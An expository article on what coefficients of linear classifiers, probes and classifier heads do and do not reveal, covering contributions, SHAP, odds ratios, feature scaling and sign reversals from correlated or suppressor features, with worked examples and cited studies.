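# What the Coefficients of Linear Probes and Classifier Heads Reveal

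## Linear classifiers, named features and the claim that they can be read

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers that describe an input (the features), multiplies each by a fixed number (its coefficient, or weight), adds the products and a constant (the intercept), and picks a class based on the total. The features often have human-readable names, such as "mentions a pathogen" or "wing colour is black". The coefficients then look like a list of reasons, each with a strength, and people in medicine, lending and AI research routinely read them that way. This reading is sometimes right, depending on what they want to find out.

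Logistic regression is the usual version for yes-or-no decisions. With three features its formula is

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where the x's are the features, the w's their coefficients, b the intercept and p the probability of "yes". The total z is the logit. It equals the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so a logit of zero means even odds. During training, an algorithm searches for the intercept and coefficients that make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible. After that the numbers stay fixed.

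Suppose a company wants to flag chatbot messages for a biosecurity review, using three yes-or-no features. The numbers here are invented.

| Feature | Coefficient | Value for one message | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pathogen | +2.0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Mentions a school or university course | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept | | | −3.0 |

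The logit is 0.5, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. If the same message had also mentioned a course, the logit would have been −0.5 and the probability 38%.

A feature's contribution to one logit is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. If one message in ten mentions a pathogen and the coefficient is 2.0, a mention contributes 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 compared with an average message. When features come in different units, analysts often standardise them first, so that each coefficient gives the change in logit for a change of one standard deviation. Adding 0.7 to a logit roughly doubles the odds, and adding 1.4 roughly quadruples them. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) give this conversion in *SeqMaestro*, a system that fits readable models to DNA and RNA sequences.

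Most training procedures also penalise large coefficients, which pulls all the coefficients toward zero (shrinkage). A ridge (L2) penalty adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the quantity that training minimises, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It makes coefficients smaller but rarely exactly zero. A lasso (L1) penalty adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) instead and sets many coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a sparse model with only a handful of features.

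### Where such classifiers occur

Some linear classifiers take named features as input. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced a design in which a network first scores an input for human concepts such as "bone spurs", and a classifier head, usually linear, then predicts a label such as arthritis severity from those scores alone. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes newer variants in which a language model writes the list of concepts and a sparse linear head weighs them. The concept scores can carry more information about the label than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage.

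A language model can also do the rating. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features for a task and judge every example against them. A ridge-penalised logistic regression, trained on the answers, assigned each feature a coefficient. Over several rounds, Haiku replaced weak features using the classifier's mistakes, its coefficients, and how much accuracy fell when a feature was removed.

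Sparse autoencoders supply named features from inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) as a mix of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Once the directions have been learned, people or language models label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

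The head over any of these features may also be a neural network, typically a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), with at least one hidden layer that mixes the features and applies a non-linear function to the result. The effect of one feature can then depend on the values of the others, and the feature has no single coefficient to read.

Linear classifiers also appear at the end of ordinary deep networks. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. In the image classifier they studied, that layer weights 2,048 unnamed features for each class.

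Lastly, a linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a network, called the host model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes on intermediate layers to see how easily each layer's activations separate the classes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, as it processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. With some pre-processing, a classifier on layer 12 reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous test statements.

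Probes had their heyday between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers soon began examining probes' coefficients as well as their accuracy. In 2019, for example, Dalvi and colleagues used probe weights to identify individual neurons that had learned a concept. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network.

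### Three questions about one number

People use a coefficient to answer at least three questions. The classifier question is what this fixed classifier computes, meaning how far its output moves when a feature changes. The data question is what goes with the label in the examples, such as whether applicants with heavy debts default more often. When the classifier is a probe, there is also the host question, which is what the underlying network actually uses. A coefficient can answer the classifier question correctly and still mislead on the other two.

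The credit-risk classifier of Butler and colleagues predicts default on home equity loans from ten features. A revolving debt burden above 40 has the largest average absolute coefficient, 0.652, and an installment burden above 85 has the smallest, 0.050. These coefficients can be read with simple arithmetic. For an applicant at even odds, adding 0.652 to the log-odds raises the predicted probability from 50% to about 66%, while adding 0.050 raises it to about 51%.

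Each coefficient describes a feature alongside the nine others, and it could have a different value if the classifier used a different set of other features. The coefficient on installment debt therefore doesn't show that such debt has little to do with default. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency, probably because frail people get vaccinated more often and also fall ill more easily. Both versions of the coefficient would correctly describe their own classifier. A feature unrelated to the label can also get a nonzero coefficient if it cancels noise in another feature, in which case it is called a suppressor.

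The credit weights also don't show how Haiku, which rated the features, would judge an applicant. When Butler and colleagues asked it to classify applicants directly, it put 81% of a balanced test set in the at-risk class and scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing. The regression scored 69.0% and predicted the two classes about equally often. It therefore weighs the evidence differently from Haiku, even though it uses Haiku's ratings.

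A more serious confusion of this kind concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this does not follow. COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and age and criminal history correlate with race, so a linear imitation can depend on race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. The coefficient on race therefore described ProPublica's model and did not establish whether COMPAS uses race. Much the same is true of a linear probe and the model it is applied to, although the probe takes the model's activations as input, while ProPublica had only COMPAS's scores.

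### Are linear models readable at all?

Even the classifier question has long been disputed, because a correct answer is of little use if nobody can understand it. Lipton divides transparency into three properties to challenge the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input and parameter makes sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how training behaves, for instance because they can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Lipton grants linear models a clear advantage only in algorithmic transparency. Nobody can simulate a linear model that has enough features, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Linear models also tend to need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as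 deep networks, and those inputs mean little individually.

Rudin argued the other side, mainly about courts and hospitals. Opaque models are often explained with a second model, which must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect explanation could replace the original. Inherently interpretable models avoid this problem because their explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes". One of Rudin's examples predicts re-arrest within three years from five yes-or-no items, each worth plus or minus one point. Two or more prior arrests add a point, and so does release between the ages of 18 and 24. Someone with just those two points scores 2, for which the printed table gives a risk of 73.1%. The table is equivalent to a logistic regression whose logit is the score minus one.

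Rudin also denies that such simplicity must reduce accuracy. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%.

Rudin's and Lipton's positions are closer than they sound. Rudin never claims that every linear model is readable. She stresses sparsity because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so a layer with 2,048 unnamed features per class would fail her test. A five-item score card would pass most of Lipton's tests.

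The best evidence on this point comes from Wong and colleagues, who compared two linear layers over the same deep features. One was an ordinary dense layer, and the other was fitted with a mix of ridge and lasso penalties, which cut the image classifier to roughly 20 features per class with a small loss of accuracy. They then showed paid annotators pictures of five features that a layer used for a class, along with their coefficients, and asked which of three photographs the model would match best to that class. Annotators guessed right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where chance is 33%.

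Reading only the largest coefficients of a dense layer is not enough to understand it. When Wong and colleagues kept just the five features with the largest weights in a sentiment classifier, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, close to chance. The remaining features alone reached 91.3%. A reader could therefore have studied the top five and learned almost nothing about how that classifier gets its answers right. In the sparse version, the five features with the largest weights alone reached 90.4%.

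One attempt to settle the matter by definition is *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), which calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. It proves that, under standard assumptions, linear models are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. But the result is about the work a computer has to do, and it covers large linear models as well as small ones. Linearity did not help the annotators who faced the dense layer. *No silver bullet*, a later reply to the case for interpretable models, argues that such models have no rigorous definition and that a widely accepted one is unlikely to appear.

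### The claim in current use

Practitioners still choose linear classifiers for their readable coefficients. Butler and colleagues chose logistic regression for its transparency, because "the learned coefficients directly indicate the contribution of each feature", and they cite Rudin for the view that regulators in finance and healthcare already accept coefficient inspection as sufficient explanation. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) describes a system that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It uses logistic regression on 17 linguistic features, partly so that each coefficient can be "directly interpreted as a measure of feature importance".

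Researchers sometimes base decisions on how they interpret coefficients. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) equates the size of a coefficient with the importance of its feature, and uses averaged coefficients to decide which 23 features to keep. *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations* (2026) treats the weights as the importance of each variable and checks them against SHAP, an attribution method that gives each feature a share of every prediction. The two agreed, but this is weak support because, for a linear model, the standard SHAP calculation, which treats features as independent, equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average.

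Other researchers are more careful. Saveliev and colleagues also read a feature's importance, and the class it favours, from its coefficient, but their software then refits the model on random halves of the data and measures how much worse the model does without each feature. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) uses a ridge penalty because its variables are correlated, and reads the signs of the coefficients as conditional associations, "not as causal effects". *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts from training data whether a language model will become misaligned, reports each of its four standardised coefficients alongside the accuracy lost when that feature is dropped.

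In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) trained linear classifiers on the words of a text to check whether a language model's explanations mention words that predict the label. Patil states that the classifiers do not directly probe the language model's internal decision process, but is less precise about the classifiers themselves, writing that a word's influence "can be directly inspected via its coefficient weight". In the experiments, Patil instead ranked words by the coefficient multiplied by the word's value in the document.

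## What a coefficient states exactly, and how units change its size

A coefficient gives the change in the logit for each extra unit of a feature when all other features stay the same. A feature's effect on a particular input's logit therefore also depends on how much of the feature that input has. This is a good reason to multiply each coefficient by the word's value before ranking, as Patil did.

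### The contribution formula

Take a logit z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let m₁, …, mₙ be the features' averages over some set of inputs. Because the formula only multiplies and adds, the average logit is b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ. Subtracting it from z removes the intercept and leaves

z − (average logit) = w₁(x₁ − m₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − mₙ)

Each term on the right is one feature's contribution. This decomposition follows from algebra, so it holds for any linear classifier regardless of its accuracy, even when the features are correlated.

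For the invented biosecurity classifier, suppose 10% of messages mention a pathogen, 20% ask for step-by-step instructions and 30% mention a course. The average logit is then −3.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = −2.8. The example message's logit of 0.5 is 3.3 above average.

| Feature | Coefficient | Value | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pathogen | +2.0 | 1 | 0.1 | +1.8 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | +1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | +1.2 |
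| Mentions a school or university course | −1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | +3.3 |

The course feature has a value of 0, so its coefficient times its value is also 0. Its contribution is still +0.3, because the feature lowers the logit in three out of ten messages and is absent from this one.

Two popular attribution methods give the same numbers for a linear score. One is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's expected output when no features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. If the model is linear and the features are independent, revealing feature i only replaces its mean mᵢ with its value xᵢ in the sum. This changes the expected output by wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) in every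 order, so the average is also wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ). *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this for independent features with any distribution. In an example from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has mean zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, the SHAP values equal the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. If they are correlated, one version of SHAP divides the total among the features differently.

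Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the starting value as the intercept b, which is right only if the features average zero. In the biosecurity example, the intercept of −3.0 plus contributions of 3.3 makes 0.3, but the logit is 0.5. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the starting value is the average output. Here that is −2.8, and adding the contributions gives the correct logit of 0.5.

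The other method is integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It averages the slope of the output with respect to a feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. For a linear score the slope is wᵢ everywhere, so the result is wᵢ times the feature's difference from its baseline value. This is the contribution if the baseline is the average input, and the coefficient times the value if the baseline is all zeros. Patil used the coefficient times the value, which practitioners regularly inspect in linear models, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Patil's product and the contribution therefore differ only in their baseline. For words the difference is usually small, since most words are absent from most texts and have averages near zero.

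Integrated gradients can also explain the probability. At each point on the line, the logistic curve scales every feature's slope by the same factor, so each feature keeps the share it had for the logit. In the example, the average message has a probability of 5.7% and the actual message 62.2%. The difference of about 57 percentage points splits into 31 for the pathogen, 21 for the instructions and 5 for the missing course.

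### Odds ratios and unequal probability steps

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding w to it multiplies the odds by e^w. This factor is the feature's odds ratio, and it is the same for every message. A pathogen mention, with its coefficient of 2.0, multiplies the odds by 7.4. A request for instructions multiplies them by 4.5, and a mention of a course multiplies them by 0.37.

The effect on the probability is not, as the same step of 2.0 shows from three starting points.

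| Logit before and after | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| +4 to +6 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p). It peaks at one quarter, when the probability is 50%, and falls toward zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Dividing a coefficient by four therefore gives an upper limit on how far one unit of the feature can move the probability. For the pathogen feature, the limit is 50 percentage points, and the change in the middle row is close to that.

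An odds ratio of 7.4 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which makes "yes" nearly 7.4 times as likely only when "yes" is rare, as in the top row. In the middle row, the probability grows only 2.7-fold. The revolving-debt coefficient in Butler and colleagues' credit model, which raised an applicant's risk from 50% to about 66%, would raise a risk of 5% only to about 9%. A claim that a feature "adds 16 points of risk" therefore needs to include the starting risk, which the coefficient doesn't give.

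### Units and the size of a coefficient

Suppose a classifier has a text-length feature with a coefficient of 0.002 per character and a yes/no flag with a coefficient of 1.5. The flag's coefficient is 750 times as large. But if texts differ by up to 3,000 characters, length can move the logit by up to 0.002 × 3,000 = 6, while the flag can move it by at most 1.5. A shift of 6 is enough to raise a text's predicted probability from 5% to 95%. Measuring length in thousands of characters would change its coefficient to 2 but leave the predictions the same.

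A real case is scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the developers of a widely used machine-learning library. It predicts the wages of 534 workers in a 1985 US survey. The largest raw coefficient, −0.117, belongs to a yes/no feature for not being a union member. Education has 0.055 per year, experience 0.035 and age −0.031. The tutorial then multiplies each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation. With the spreads in the full survey, union membership drops to about −0.04, education rises to 0.14, age to −0.36 and experience to 0.43. (Age and experience are strongly correlated, which makes both of their coefficients unstable.)

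The output also has units, and the tutorial gets them wrong. It interprets the education coefficient as about 5 cents an hour for each year of schooling. But the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so an extra year of education multiplies the predicted wage by 10^0.055, an increase of about 13%. In logistic regression the output is always in log-odds, which avoids this confusion but not the one about the features' units.

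### What standardising does

The products in the wage example are standardised coefficients, which do not depend on whether someone counted characters or thousands of characters. They work well for features that vary smoothly. For yes/no features, they mix the size of the raw coefficient with how common the feature is, because a flag present in a share q of inputs has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 for a flag on half the inputs and about 0.1 for a flag on one input in a hundred.

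| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length in characters | 0.002 | 600 | 1.2 |
| Flag on half of messages | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Flag on 1% of messages | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The two flags have the same effect on a message that carries them, but the rare one looks five times weaker. Schielzeth (2010), in *Simple means to improve the interpretability of regression coefficients*, advises against standardising yes/no features, because the coefficient would no longer describe the difference between having the feature and lacking it. Schielzeth also describes a compromise by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who divides continuous features by two standard deviations and leaves the flags alone. Text length would then have a coefficient of 2.4 and both flags 1.5. This comparison is fair for a flag on half the messages, but, as Schielzeth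 notes, it makes the rare flag look large relative to how seldom it matters. No single number can express both the size of a feature's effect and how often the feature is present, so for rare flags it is better to report the raw coefficient together with the share of inputs that have the feature.

Standardised coefficients also change when the population does. If the company used the same classifier on a service where messages are short, with a standard deviation of 150 characters instead of 600, the standardised coefficient for length would fall from 1.2 to 0.3. If 20% of messages there carried the flag, instead of 1%, its standardised coefficient would rise from 0.15 to 0.6. The flag would then have the larger standardised coefficient, even though the classifier is the same. Contributions would also change, because the averages do. The flag would contribute 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to a message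 that has it, instead of 1.5 × 0.99 = 1.49. The difference between having the flag and lacking it would still be 1.5.

Critics have long objected that standardised coefficients depend on the sample in this way. Schielzeth suggests publishing the means and standard deviations alongside them so that readers can convert back, or using a standard deviation from a larger reference sample. For the classifier question, that answers the objection. Schielzeth attributes a different criticism to Bring (1994), that a coefficient describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, but an ordinary standard deviation includes variation that normally comes with changes in the others. Bring wanted to use only the variation that remains among inputs that are alike in every other feature. Schielzeth prefers the full variation because it is easier to interpret. It also seems more useful for someone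 asking how far the classifier's output varies in practice.

Standardising features before training can change the classifier's predictions. Without a penalty, changing a feature's units only rescales its coefficient. A ridge penalty adds λ times the square of each coefficient to the training loss, so its size depends on the units. If text length has a coefficient of 0.002 when measured in characters, it needs a coefficient of 2 when measured in thousands of characters to have the same effect. This raises its penalty from 0.000004λ to 4λ, a million times as much, so training would push the length coefficient much harder toward zero.

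This may explain a difficulty that Sharratt, Smith and colleagues (2025) had in *Feature-based analysis of oral narratives from Afrikaans and isiXhosa children*. They trained ridge-penalised logistic regressions on stories told by about 200 children per language, to find out which features go with needing language support. Because the features had different scales, they decided not to use the weights to measure importance. Normalising the features first made performance on the development set substantially worse, so they kept the raw values and measured importance by shuffling features instead. The drop could be partly chance, since the development set had only 38 children per language. Either way, they could have trained on raw values and then, without changing any prediction, multiplied each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, as the scikit-learn tutorial does.

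### A weight of 0.00036

Sparse autoencoder features have no natural unit like years or characters, so their weights are especially hard to judge. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, which scores chatbot answers to guide training. They attached a sparse autoencoder halfway up a Llama-3 model. For each answer, the autoencoder keeps at most 3 in every 1,024 features active, and a linear head computes the reward as the weighted sum of their activations. GPT-4o then labelled the features based on texts that activate them.

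Zhang and colleagues list "Guidance and support" as a positive feature, with a weight of +0.00036. "Calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088. A feature counts only when its activation is above zero, so the sign of its weight determines whether it raises or lowers the reward. "Guidance and support" therefore raises the reward whenever it is active. The size of the effect also depends on the activation, but the list gives only each feature's weight, label and example texts. "Guidance and support" would add 0.00036 to the reward if its typical activation were 1, and 0.36 if it were 1,000.

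These would be very different reward models. The training method converts the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability that people prefer the first, using the logistic curve from logistic regression. If the answers are otherwise equal, a reward advantage of 0.00036 gives the first a 50.01% chance of being preferred, and an advantage of 0.36 gives it a 59% chance.

The small weights also don't show that the features matter little. Zhang and colleagues made three passes over roughly 80,000 comparisons in batches of 512, or about 470 updates, with a learning rate of 0.000004. They most likely used the Adam optimiser for this stage, which typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. If the head started near zero, its weights would probably have stayed below about 0.002 however useful the features were.

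Comparisons within the list are a little safer, because Zhang and colleagues keep every feature's direction at unit length when training the autoencoder, which gives the activations a common scale. But features can still differ in how strongly they activate, which the weights don't measure. "Guidance and support" has less than half the weight of "Calculations and programming", yet it would add more to an answer's reward if it were three times as active.

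Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem by measuring changes in the reward directly. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant and scored a benchmark again. Rewards for good answers to safety questions clearly rose, while all other rewards hardly changed. Changing a weight cannot affect an answer in which the feature is inactive, so part of this result was certain in advance. But the test also showed that the feature's activations are concentrated on the answers its label would suggest, and are strong enough there for its weight to matter.

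### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear head usually computes one logit per class and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Adding the same number to a feature's weight in every class therefore doesn't change any predictions. Suppose the company sorts messages into "allow", "review" and "block", and a pathogen mention has weights of −1, 0 and 2 for these classes. Weights of 2, 3 and 5 would give the same probabilities, even though a pathogen mention seems to count against "allow" in the first version and in favour of it in the second. Only the differences between the classes' weights are meaningful. In both versions, a mention multiplies the odds of "block" against "allow" by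 e³, or about 20.

A ridge penalty makes the weights unique by selecting the version in which each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes, because that version has the smallest sum of squares. Here the weights would be −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Each weight is still a comparison with the average of all the classes, so adding a fourth class could change them all.

Applying SHAP to the logits leaves the ambiguity in place. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* proves that SHAP's standard requirements force it to treat each output separately. Adding 3 to each of the weights −1, 0 and 2 therefore adds 3(x − m) to the feature's SHAP value for every class, even though the classifier's predictions stay the same. Applying SHAP to the difference between two logits avoids this.

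A small increase in a feature raises a class's probability when the feature's weight for that class exceeds the average of its weights for all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. The sign of a weight, even a ridge-chosen one, therefore does not determine whether the feature makes the class more likely. If a message has probabilities of 80% for "allow", 15% for "review" and 5% for "block", adding a pathogen mention raises "review" to 18%, mostly at the expense of "allow". If the probabilities start at 5%, 15% and 80% instead, the same mention lowers "review" to 2.5%, because "block" gains even more. With two classes, the direction of the effect does not depend on the starting probabilities, and the single coefficient of logistic regression is the difference between the two classes' weights.

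### Influence on one input

The size of a feature's coefficient can be a poor guide to the feature's influence on a particular decision. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, look for small sets of features that are enough to make a decision likely. In one example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the classifier answers "yes" if the total is at least 5. An input with the values 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total of 6. The absence of the third feature supports the "yes", because its negative weight would have lowered the total to 3.

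To compare explanations, Subercaseaux and colleagues fix some of the features and set the others at random. The answer stays "yes" 7 times in 8 if they fix the first and third features, but 5 times in 8 if they fix the first and fourth, although the fourth feature is present and has a positive weight. They score each feature in a "yes" decision as its weight if it is present and minus its weight if it is absent. This score is twice the feature's contribution when every feature is present in half of all inputs.

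Assuming that half of the inputs have a feature greatly overstates how much its absence contributes when the feature is rare. If only 1% of inputs mentioned a pathogen (the third feature), not mentioning one would contribute −3 × (0 − 0.01) = +0.03, compared with +1.5 if half of them did.

The measures can differ widely, as they do for the flag on 1% of messages. Its standardised coefficient is 0.15, and its average absolute contribution across all messages is 0.03, but its contribution in a message that carries the flag is 1.49. A company that ranked features by either of the first two numbers would put this one near the bottom and might remove it. Any message whose logit the flag had raised from −1 to +0.5 would then drop from a 62% probability of needing review to 27%.

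## How correlated features share, swap and reverse their coefficients

Training fits all of a classifier's coefficients together, so each one depends on which other features are available. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination could therefore have a positive coefficient in one classifier and a negative one in another.

With two features, a short formula shows how this happens. Suppose the company from the earlier examples wants to predict the risk score that human reviewers give each message. It standardises the score and both features, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then fits a linear model by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. These are

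w₁ = (r₁ − r·r₂) / (1 − r²)

w₂ = (r₂ − r·r₁) / (1 − r²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the features' correlations with the score, and r is their correlation with each other. If r is zero, each coefficient is simply the feature's own correlation with the score. Logistic regression has no such formula, but correlated features affect its coefficients in much the same way.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | r₁ | r₂ | r | w₁ | w₂ |
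|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pathogen | Mentions a disease | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mentions a pathogen | Mentions a disease | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mentions a pathogen | Mentions a disease | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| Number of technical terms | Message length | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 |

If pathogen and disease mentions correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.5 with the score, each gets a coefficient of 0.28, although either would get 0.5 alone. If disease mentions correlate only 0.4 with the score, their coefficient is 0, because their overlap with pathogen mentions already accounts for a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Without the pathogen feature, it would be 0.4. If disease mentions correlate 0.35 with the score, their coefficient is negative, even though messages that mention a disease still tend to be riskier than others.

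Message length is a suppressor. It has no correlation with risk, but long messages contain more technical terms regardless of risk, so the model corrects for length by giving it a negative coefficient. Including length raises the share of the score's variance that the model explains from 25% to 39%.

Reversed signs also occur in real data. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, give the correlations in a body-fat dataset. Weight and abdomen size correlate 0.62 and 0.82 with body fat, and 0.87 with each other. From these correlations, the formula gives abdomen size a coefficient of about 1.15 and weight a coefficient of about −0.38. Heavier people have more body fat on average, but among people with the same abdomen size, the heavier ones have less, perhaps because they are taller or more muscular.

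### "Holding the others constant"

When a regression predicts a risk score from message length and the number of technical terms, the coefficient of length can be found from two leftovers. One is the part of length that remains after predicting length from the number of terms, and the other is the part of the score that remains after predicting the score from the number of terms. The coefficient is the slope of the score's leftover against length's leftover, and statisticians call the graph of the two an added-variable plot. Hoaglin (2016) gives this account in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, and argues that the usual reading of a coefficient, as the effect of one feature while the others stay constant, does not describe how regression works.

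The leftover of feature 1 is x₁ − r·x₂, which has a variance of 1 − r². Its covariance with the leftover of the score is r₁ − r·r₂, and dividing this covariance by the variance gives the formula for w₁. The coefficient of −0.47 therefore means that, among messages with the same number of technical terms, longer ones tend to have lower risk scores.

Hoaglin illustrates this with 22 foreign cars from 1978. When weight is the only feature, each extra 1,000 pounds goes with 2.16 more gallons of fuel per 100 miles. After Hoaglin adds engine displacement, which correlates strongly with weight, weight's coefficient falls to 0.40 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heavy cars still burn more fuel, but few of them have small engines, so there is little data on the effect of weight alone.

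Hoaglin's main objection to "held constant" is that the data may contain hardly any cases in which one feature changes and the others do not. Sometimes such cases are impossible, as when a model includes both x and x². Hoaglin accepts that the coefficient shows how the prediction would change if someone could change one feature alone. The objection therefore weakens the "held constant" reading as a description of the data, but not as a description of the classifier.

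A feature's coefficient depends as much on the other features in the model as on the data. Hoaglin points out that 2x + 5t and −3x + 5(t + x) are the same model, yet x has a coefficient of 2 when the other feature is t and −3 when it is t + x. Hu and Yang prove that, in least squares, for any dataset and any chosen set of coefficients, there is a whole region of possible extra variables that would reverse the signs of those coefficients and no others. With a large enough pool of candidate variables, a researcher can probably find one, and the reversed coefficients may be statistically significant.

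The same thing can happen without any intent to mislead. Hu and Yang cite a study of economic growth that considered 67 possible explanatory variables and ran nearly 89 million regressions. Half of the 18 top-ranked variables had coefficients that changed sign in more than 2% of the draws.

### Signals and distractors

Neuroscientists encountered suppressors when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and treated the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that such a map can be badly wrong. In their simplest example, electrode A picks up the brain signal of interest plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, while electrode B picks up only the distractor. Subtracting B from A recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier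 has weights of +1 and −1. A surgeon who used large weights to locate the source of the signal might therefore cut in the wrong place.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the feature that carries the signal. In another of their examples, the average reading at electrode A is +1.5 in one class of trials and −1.5 in the other, while the average at B is 0 in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 at A and 0.15 at B, with a covariance of −0.30. Readings from A correlate 0.83 with the class, and those from B only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives B twice the weight of A, and its output correlates 0.92 with the class. Both weights are positive, so you cannot tell from the signs which electrode is the suppressor.

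Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. To judge whether someone's blood pressure is unusual, a classifier has to correct for age, so age gets a nonzero coefficient.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that normal blood pressure rises by 0.5 points per year of age. The classifier might then have a coefficient of +0.04 per point of blood pressure and −0.02 per year of age. If one healthy person is 20 years older than another, their blood pressure is typically 10 points higher. The higher blood pressure adds 0.4 to the logit and the extra years subtract 0.4, so the classifier gives both people the same risk. The negative coefficient on age therefore doesn't show that older people are less likely to have the disease.

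### Whether the classifier uses age

The coefficient on age correctly describes how the model uses age. If someone edits the age field and leaves blood pressure alone, the logit changes by 0.02 per year. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the label. A suppressor influences the model without being related to the label, so its coefficient is misleading when read as evidence of such a relationship in the data.

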